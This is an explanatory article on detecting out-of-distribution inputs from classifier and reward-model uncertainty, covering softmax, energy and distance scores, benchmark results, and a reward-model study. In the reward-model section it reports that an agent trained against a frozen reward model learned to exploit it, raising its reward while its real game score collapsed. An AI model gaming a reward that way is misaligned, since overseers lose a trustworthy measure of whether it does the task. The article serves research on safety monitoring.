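# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the uncertainty of classifiers and reward models

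## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what is a model uncertain about?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Suppose a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) has only the classes "cat" and "dog". Given a photograph of an airplane, it must answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. The classifier also attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer. If confidence tends to be low on airplanes, an operator can catch them by setting low-confidence inputs aside. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that the safeguard is unreliable, because the classifier may be confident anyway if the airplane happens to have some of the features that separate cats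 from dogs.

Standard training relies on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It fails in ordinary use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a driving system that encounters objects absent from its training data and should hand control to the driver.

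### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels still belong to the known set, as with a blurred photo or a cartoon of a dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the distribution of labels given an input. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no class in the training data, such as a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle class. The two shifts can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent.

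Researchers also sort OOD inputs into "near" and "far", according to how much they resemble the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection methods. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, their near-OOD images show other specific objects, such as bottles and apples, and their far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, resemblance was too hard to judge, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" then means "hard to detect", so it would be circular to explain a detector's failure on those sets by their nearness. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the terms differently, so that near-OOD data have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have a large covariate shift.

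Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues keep the blurred dog in-distribution, because a good classifier should still answer "dog". Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial and treat semantic shift as the mainstream target, but they allow exceptions, such as medical image classifiers that should answer only on images just like their training images. More generally, they describe OOD detection as looking for inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Work on language models can use the term more loosely. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts harmless conversations translated into Swahili as OOD, although the correct label, "safe", is one of its classifiers' two labels.

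*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods meant to detect new classes had mostly been detecting covariate shift. This works when the new classes also look different, but fails when a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar style. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the shift in the test.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every $\delta$ below 1, some region holds more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and a vanishingly small share of the reference distribution's. A car photograph is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals under this definition, because the pair "car image, car label" has no probability there. The definition is stricter than everyday usage. Li and colleagues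 discuss a toy case in which ID numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD numbers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The two distributions overlap everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues' definition does not cover them. Whether a number is OOD in this case depends on which distribution produced it, and no detector could tell that for the value 1, which is equally probable under both.

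### Three questions about one input

Someone who treats low confidence as a warning may want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which of the known labels is right, or whether the model's answer will be wrong.

The answers can differ for the same photograph. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may come from the training distribution even though it is unclear which label is right. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a shifted distribution, but the right label is clear and the classifier may still choose it. The classifier may also label an ordinary photograph of an odd-looking dog "cat", even though the photograph comes from a familiar source and the right label is clear. The airplane photograph comes from a different source, and the classifier must get it wrong because none of the available labels is right.

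Li and colleagues define label uncertainty as doubt about which known label is right, and OOD uncertainty as doubt about whether the input is ID or OOD. They object that methods based on a classifier's outputs measure label uncertainty and report it as OOD uncertainty. Predicting errors is a separate goal from both, and leads to selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is likely enough to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated error prediction and OOD detection as two problems but tested the same score on both, which may be one reason people still confuse the two.

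### Logits, softmax and confidence

That number comes out of the last step of the classifier. For each class $k$ the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logit for "cat" is 4 and the logit for "dog" is 1, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence is 0.95, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

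The probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of them". With two classes, the confidence can't fall below 0.5, whatever the picture shows. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 14 and 11 give the same 0.95 confidence as 4 and 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a lot because the exponential grows so fast. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They concluded that softmax probability is a poor direct measure of confidence, but that it still tends to be lower on errors and OOD inputs than on correct answers.

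### Noise, ignorance and calibration

Low confidence can have more than one cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too dark for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, such as a training set with only three pictures of a particular breed. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models for the same task (an ensemble) and measure how much they disagree. The distinction looks promising for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input should produce epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

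Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible, but add that neither notion is absolute. For example, if an animal classifier gets a recording of each animal's voice along with its picture, some of the noise goes away, but the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) raises the case of a model that is too simple for its task. A better model will remove the resulting uncertainty but more data will not, and schools of thought differ on whether that uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

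*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises the most relevant objection for OOD detection. Some ignorance persists no matter how much data a model gets from its deployment distribution, but a single sample from elsewhere would remove it. The cat-dog classifier is in a similar position, since another million photographs of cats and dogs would teach it nothing about airplanes.

Calibration concerns something else, whether confidence matches accuracy. In the example of Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Suppose only 60 are correct; the gap is then 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

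$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_i) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

If those 100 predictions make up half of the test set and the other half has no gap, the ECE is 0.1.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. But calibration depends on the inputs as well as the model. On a test set of airplanes, the cat-dog classifier has an accuracy of zero and a confidence of at least 0.5, so its ECE is at least 0.5, even if it is well calibrated on cats and dogs.

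### How to score a detector

Suppose a classifier with several classes gives four ID inputs confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs confidences of 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. A detector that flags low-confidence inputs will do fairly well, but not perfectly.

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input, which here means a lower confidence. The four OOD inputs and four ID inputs form 16 pairs. The OOD input at 0.97 has lower confidence than one ID input, the one at 0.70 has lower confidence than three, and those at 0.55 and 0.40 have lower confidence than all four. The OOD input therefore has lower confidence in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation.

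AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so a detector can score well even when its confidences are implausible as probabilities. The digit classifier above had an average confidence of 91% on noise, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

A detector also needs a threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID inputs, the nearest equivalent is to accept all four, which requires a confidence threshold of 0.60. The detector then also accepts half of the OOD inputs, those at 0.97 and 0.70.

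"FPR" stands for false positive rate, and the term needs care. In FPR@95 as just defined, ID is the positive class, and a false positive is an OOD input that slips through. Yang and colleagues use that convention when they describe the evaluation of anomaly detectors. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so on their definition a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags by mistake, and the 95% refers to the OOD inputs it must catch. On the toy data, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging everything at 0.97 or below, which includes three of the four ID inputs. The same eight numbers give 0.50 under one convention and 0.75 under the other. (AUROC is the same either way.)

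Work on guard models, classifiers that label a language-model conversation safe or unsafe, also counts false alarms. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that it flags 1% of safe in-distribution conversations, which is their false positive rate. A low rate means that the monitor seldom raises false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor misses inputs it should flag.

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags about 500 ID inputs. Even if the detector also caught all 10 OOD inputs, about 98% of its flags would be false alarms.

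### Reward models

A reward model scores behaviour where a classifier assigns a class. In the common case for language models, it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, after training on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. The formula that connects rewards to choices bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

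$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The difference $m = r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The last figure matches the cat-dog example because the Bradley–Terry formula is a softmax over two classes, "A is better" and "B is better", with the rewards as logits. Even two nonsensical responses to a prompt unlike any in training have a margin, and therefore a probability.

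A reward model used in training is much more likely than an image classifier to receive unfamiliar inputs, because the system that learns from its rewards changes its behaviour as it learns. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research agenda for this arrangement, in which a user trains a reward model by giving feedback and the model then supplies rewards to a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial which actions earn reward). They wanted the reward model to be accurate even in situations the agent had never visited, so that it could lead the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. They also reproduced a result from Atari games in which a new agent, trained with a frozen reward model, learned to exploit it. The agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

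Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution to distribution shift. As a stopgap, they suggested widening the training distribution, or detecting OOD inputs and deferring to a human operator. They thought good uncertainty estimates from the reward model would help identify the situations where human feedback would be most informative, and would let the agent hand over to a human or act more cautiously when uncertainty was large. But they cautioned that handling OOD situations reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018.

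## How is a classifier's low confidence turned into an OOD score?

The simplest detectors use one ordinary classifier trained on ID data. For each new input, the operator runs the classifier once and reduces its output to a number, the score. The operator also computes this score on held-out ID inputs and chooses a threshold that most of them, usually 95%, pass. The system flags any new input whose score fails the threshold.

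Choosing the threshold requires no OOD data, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. But this means the operator controls only how many ID inputs the system flags, while the number of OOD inputs it catches depends on what arrives. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set a threshold for each of eight ImageNet classifiers at the 5th percentile of its scores on 48,365 ImageNet validation images, then applied it to a range of OOD test sets. One of these sets, their own, consists of 655 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that turned out to show none of ImageNet's thousand classes.

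Researchers call such methods post-hoc, because they work on a finished classifier. An operator can add one to a network that somebody else trained.

### Scores from the logits

Four common scores use only the logits $z_k$ or the softmax probabilities $p_k$:

| Score | Formula | Suggests OOD when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | low |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | high |
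| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | low |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | high |

MSP depends only on the top probability, while entropy depends on all the probabilities. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice the two scores behave much alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals a constant minus the entropy, and its results closely tracked those of MSP.

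The maximum logit and the energy score are computed from the logits without the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With $K$ classes, the negative energy is at least the maximum logit and at most $\log K$ above it, so these two scores are also closely related. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs, their FPR@95 differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for each of the eight classifiers.

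### What temperature does to MSP

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the class probabilities more equal. For the cat-dog classifier with logits of 4 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82. People mostly use this to improve calibration, choosing $T$ on held-out data.

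With two classes, MSP depends only on the gap between the logits divided by $T$, so a higher temperature lowers every confidence without changing the order of the inputs, and AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes the order can change, although *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) states the two-class result for MSP in general. For example, inputs with logits (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8, 8) have MSPs of 0.73 and 0.79 at $T=1$, so the first looks more OOD. At $T=5$ their MSPs are 0.51 and 0.43, so the second looks more OOD.

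Temperature scaling can have little effect on detection. In the results *RankOOD* (2025) lists for a 200-class version of ImageNet, it lowered MSP's average false positive rate from 35.4% to 34.0% on far-OOD images and left it at 54.8% on near-OOD images. The energy score can also take a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 towards 1,000 made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart, so they recommend leaving it at 1.

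### The 2016 baseline

Papers still compare new detectors with MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. They tested it on image, text and speech classifiers. For error prediction, they measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on ordinary test data. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10, 0.87 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and 0.82 for a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

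For OOD detection, they compared the confidence on ID test inputs with the confidence on inputs from elsewhere. Some of their results:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Film reviews | product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
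| Posts from 15 newsgroups | posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | blog text | 0.61 | 93% |
| English speech | English speech with airport noise | 0.99 | 59% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 64% |

The last column illustrates their warning that raw confidence misleads even where the ranking is useful. Flagging every input below 80% confidence would miss most of the printed characters, because the digit classifier's average confidence on them was 92%. The threshold therefore has to be set from each classifier's own scores on ID data. The ranking was less useful on the blog text, which was close in style to the newspaper training text and had an AUROC not far above chance.

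A shift that barely affects a classifier's answers may also have little effect on its confidence. In a second speech experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a different network, which misclassified 29.7% of sound frames in clean recordings and 30.4% in noisy ones. MSP had an average AUROC of only 0.80 for detecting the altered or foreign recordings, and 0.68 for restaurant noise. They also attached an extra module and trained it to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones. It reached an average AUROC of 0.97, although the test noises were of different kinds from those in its training. The information needed to detect the shift was therefore available, but most of it did not show up in the confidence.

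MSP has performed well at predicting a classifier's errors. Kalita and Singh compared it with a score that makes six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Across 201 evaluations, MSP detected errors on clean images better on average in every model family, and it needed only one run of the network per image.

### Equal confidence, different energy

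Suppose a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (10, 5, 0) and another the logits (5, 0, −5). The gaps between the logits are the same, so both inputs get the same probabilities, with an MSP of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.04. No score that uses only the probabilities can tell the inputs apart. But their energies are about −10.0 and −5.0, so a detector with an energy threshold of −7 would accept the first and flag the second as OOD.

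Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its confidence was 1.00 on an ID photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.2 and −7.1. They explain the difference with an identity that follows directly from the definitions:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = E + \max_k z_k$$

ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit than OOD inputs. Adding the two terms partly cancels these differences, so MSP loses information about the overall level of the logits, which the energy keeps.

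The trouble is that the usual training loss doesn't determine that level. For an input with correct label $y$, the loss is

$$\ell(z,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now add the same number $c(x)$ to every logit, where $c(x)$ can be different for each input $x$:

$$-(z_y + c(x)) + \log\sum_j e^{z_j + c(x)} = -z_y - c(x) + c(x) + \log\sum_j e^{z_j} = \ell(z,y)$$

Adding $c(x)$ to every logit leaves the loss, the probabilities and the classifier's answer unchanged, but it changes the energy to $E(x) - c(x)$. In the example, adding 5 to each logit of the second input turns (5, 0, −5) into (10, 5, 0) and removes the difference in energy between the two inputs.

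One can even choose $c(x) = 2E(x)$, which turns every energy into its negative. The new classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence on every possible input, but it ranks them by energy in exactly the opposite order. An energy detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would drop to 0.1. (A reward model has a similar gap, because its usual loss depends only on differences between rewards.)

Changing $c(x)$ changes the energy but not the density of the training data. This counts against Liu and colleagues' claim that energy is provably aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a high energy means a rare input. If energy does track how familiar an input is, something other than the value of the loss must be responsible.

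### Why energy can still beat MSP

The way training lowers the loss is probably part of the explanation. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for each of the others, and these derivatives sum to zero. If an input's logits could move freely, each training step would raise the correct logit and lower the others by the same total amount, so the average logit would stay the same while the gaps widened. For example, training might move the logits from (0, 0, 0), with an energy of −1.1, to (10, −5, −5), with an energy of −10.0.

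The same cancellation happens in the last layer of a real network, even though the network can't adjust each input's logits separately. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the weights of the different classes sum to zero, so the average of those weights stays at its small starting value. Training inputs therefore tend to end up with large gaps between their logits, a high top logit and a low energy. An unfamiliar input with few of the features learned in training may get logits closer to zero, and so a higher energy. This isn't guaranteed, because adding a constant to all of an input's logits wouldn't change the loss.

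Energy also has an advantage over MSP when the correct label is unclear. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits outputs the logits (5, 5, −10) for a photograph of a cat with a dog, and (2, −1, −1) for an airplane that looks faintly like a cat. The MSPs are 0.50 and 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks the airplane as more familiar. The energies are −5.7 and −2.1, which is the right order because lower energy indicates a more familiar input. The photograph's MSP is low because the cat and dog classes split the probability, but its energy still reflects how strongly it matches both classes.

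Whether OOD inputs produce small logits depends on the network. The last layer computes the logits from a vector of internal numbers, called features, so short feature vectors tend to give small logits. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, cite earlier work in which OOD inputs typically had shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. They say that this work mostly used simple networks with unusually long training, and that the pattern does not hold in general.

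The experimental results are also mixed. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets. Replacing MSP with energy cut the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the datasets, textures and house numbers. With CIFAR-100, the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 80% to 74%. For text, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that energy separated familiar from unfamiliar user requests better than softmax scores did.

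Results on more recent classifiers are mixed. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that energy had a lower FPR@95 than MSP for seven of eight classifiers, all except ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. But energy had the higher AUROC for only three of the eight. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers, energy reduced FPR@95 from 70.5% to 67.2%, while AUROC dropped from 0.744 to 0.689. Energy thus did better at one threshold but worse over the full range of thresholds, so the choice between the two scores depends on which of these matters more.

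An operator can also change the loss so that it does fix the level of the logits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier with an added penalty on ID images whose energy was too high and on outlier images whose energy was too low. The share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID fell to 3.3%. A similar method, which trains the classifier to give uniform softmax probabilities on outliers, reached 8.5%. But both methods need a large collection of outlier images for training (here, 80 million small web images, minus those in CIFAR), so they lose the advantage of needing only ID data.

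### Distance in feature space

The main alternative to these scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which reads the features just before the logits. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of input $x$, $\mu_c$ for the mean feature vector of the training inputs in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

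$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. A large distance suggests an OOD input. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, with the same shape for every class, but Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption badly. On NINCO, a set of near-OOD images for ImageNet, the method missed 58.2% of OOD images with one network and 31.3% with another that was slightly less accurate as a classifier. In the first network, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the Gaussian assumption allows, and inputs with short vectors had small distances even when they were OOD. Even plain black images could pass as in-distribution for this reason. Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length 1 before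 computing the distance, which consistently improved detection in tests on 44 ImageNet models.

### Results on current benchmarks

OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, reports near and far OOD separately. For ImageNet, its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD sets include plants from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares post-hoc methods on it. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

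| Score | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.860 | 0.735 |
| GEN (a later softmax-based score) | 0.898 | 0.769 | 0.914 | 0.763 |
| ASH (alters activations inside the network) | 0.957 | 0.782 | 0.516 | 0.532 |
| SCALE (a refinement of ASH) | 0.965 | 0.814 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.926 | 0.790 |
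| Bounding boxes | 0.951 | 0.786 | 0.920 | 0.823 |

The paper proposes the bounding-box method, which records the range each internal feature covers on groups of training images and counts how many of a new image's features fall outside those ranges.

Almost every entry in the table does worse on near OOD than on far OOD, and improvements over MSP are smaller on near OOD. On ResNet-50, the best score in the table beats MSP by 0.113 on far-OOD images and by 0.054 on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, however, MSP does slightly better on the near-OOD sets (0.803) than on the far-OOD sets (0.778).

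The results also depend heavily on the network. ASH and SCALE, which change the activations and then compute an energy-style score, work very well on ResNet-50. But ASH is close to chance on the vision transformer, and on Swin-T, another transformer, it is below chance for both near and far OOD. The Mahalanobis distance does poorly on ResNet-50 and well on the vision transformer. A good benchmark result with one network is therefore weak evidence that a score will work with another. The kind of data may matter too, as *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) points out that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural-image benchmarks.

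Rozumnyi and colleagues give a more optimistic picture, because they report the best of 21 scores for each network and test set. The table gives the share of OOD images that slip through at the 95% threshold, followed by the AUROC:

| OOD test set | Kind | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 31.4% / 0.938 | 1.2% / 0.998 |
| Textures | far | 33.7% / 0.912 | 21.2% / 0.941 |
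| NINCO | near | 59.4% / 0.865 | 16.9% / 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 73.1% / 0.783 | 33.1% / 0.927 |
| ImageNet-OOD | new classes from a larger ImageNet collection | 64.1% / 0.856 | 18.8% / 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | mislabelled images from ImageNet itself | 80.2% / 0.742 | 65.0% / 0.842 |

An operator could not reliably match these figures, because picking the best score for each test set requires labelled OOD images. Even so, changing the network makes a large difference. On NINCO, the best result is 59.4% for ResNet-50 and 16.9% for EVA02-L.

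Some of that improvement may come from EVA02-L's broader training data. ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, whereas EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. EVA02-L had therefore probably trained on many of the classes in ImageNet-OOD, which count as OOD because they are not among the thousand it now has to choose from.

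Errors in the test sets distort the figures in the other direction. Many of the older OOD sets contain images that show an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counts a detector as wrong for accepting them. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used hand-cleaned samples of 11 such sets, the average share of images that EVA02-L accepted fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the share for textures fell from 21.2% to 9.7%.

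The mislabelled ImageNet photographs are much harder to detect than any of these sets. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". Three annotators examined the candidate images, using image searches and model-generated descriptions, and kept only those they could assign to a definite class outside ImageNet's list. Because these photographs went through the same collection process as the ID images, a detector can't rely on differences in source or style. Every combination of the eight classifiers and 21 scores let through at least 64.4% of them. However, ImageNet's training images may contain similar labelling mistakes, and if they do, a classifier that confidently labels a barb "electric ray" is partly reproducing errors in its training data.

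Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. With these models, one can add names of things outside the known classes and score an image by the share of its similarity that goes to the known names. The added names supply the "none of them" option that an ordinary softmax lacks. They had the language model GPT-5.4 list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. With these names, the best vision-language model failed to flag 51.3% of the mislabelled photographs, compared with 71.8% for the best score without extra names. When they supplied the true names of the 522 unlisted classes instead, the figure fell to 6.0%. The model's features could therefore separate most of these photographs from the known classes if someone had named the right alternatives beforehand.

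## How does the method carry over to a reward model?

A reward model has no list of classes, but the Bradley–Terry formula is a softmax over two responses to the same prompt, with their rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ as the logits. The confidence is therefore the sigmoid of the absolute reward margin:

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(|r_A - r_B|)$$

The energy score carries over in the same way:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right)$$

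Rewards of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73 and an energy of about −2.3. As with classifiers, low confidence or high energy suggests an OOD input. Entropy adds nothing here, because with two classes it ranks pairs by uncertainty in the same order as confidence.

Both scores apply to a prompt and two responses, but a reinforcement-learning system may query the reward model with one response at a time. With one response, there is no margin, and the energy is just the negative of the reward. The operator therefore needs a second response to the same prompt, such as another sample from the same language model.

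### A first test on summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI applied the method to a reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). The OpenAssistant project had built the reward model on DeBERTa, a language model from 2021. The test data came from Summarize From Feedback, a dataset of human choices between two summaries of the same text. The text is the prompt and the summaries are the responses.

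English pairs counted as ID. LeVine and colleagues made OOD pairs by using software to translate the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German. The table gives averages over the three languages. The last two columns show how well the energy score separated the translated pairs from the English ones.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
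| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. The energy score also detected translated responses better than translated prompts, but it was a weak detector throughout. If FPR@95 has its usual meaning, a threshold that accepts 95% of English pairs also accepted 60% to 72% of the translated pairs. A random score would accept 95% of them.

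If the reward model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives a rough estimate of 87% on the English pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Translating the responses would then have lowered confidence by only 1 point, while accuracy fell by almost 7, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of the pairs on which the model had become less reliable. The estimate would also explain why calibration improved with translated prompts, since they would have lowered the model's excessive confidence more than its accuracy.

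Translation gives only one size of shift. To vary the size, LeVine and colleagues changed each word with some probability by deleting it, replacing it with a random word or inserting a random word. At a probability of 25%, one of their prompts contains the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They repeated each experiment ten times with different random changes.

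With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident than on the originals. With many changes, confidence also fell quickly and moved closer to accuracy, making calibration even better than on the originals. The translated pairs gave results similar to those for responses with about 15% of words changed. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the model's multilingual pretraining gave translations similar internal features to the English originals.

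A reward model can be well calibrated far from its training data even when its choices are no better than chance. The cat-dog classifier is always wrong about airplanes, but when a reward model compares two responses, one always counts as correct, even if both are gibberish. A reward model that gives all gibberish the same reward has a confidence of 0.5 and an average accuracy of 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its low confidence makes the gibberish easier to detect. Lightly changed responses are more of a problem because the model's accuracy on them falls more than its confidence does.

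LeVine and colleagues also caution that the original human choices, which they used to score the scrambled pairs, may no longer hold after heavy changes. Once most words are random, nobody can say which summary is better, so part of the measured loss of accuracy may come from meaningless labels. They included the heavy changes only to show the pattern at its extreme, and they don't claim that random word changes resemble any real distribution shift.

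Even completely random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model may have rated many summaries on their own qualities, such as fluency, while making little use of the text they were supposed to summarise. If so, a score computed from its rewards is unlikely to detect an unfamiliar prompt.

LeVine and colleagues chose energy over confidence because most OOD benchmarks for classifiers favoured energy and because it needs only the model's outputs. Energy was also the better detector in their own tests with scrambled words. The reasons, which concern what each score measures in a reward model, are less reassuring than the result.

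### Small margins on familiar prompts

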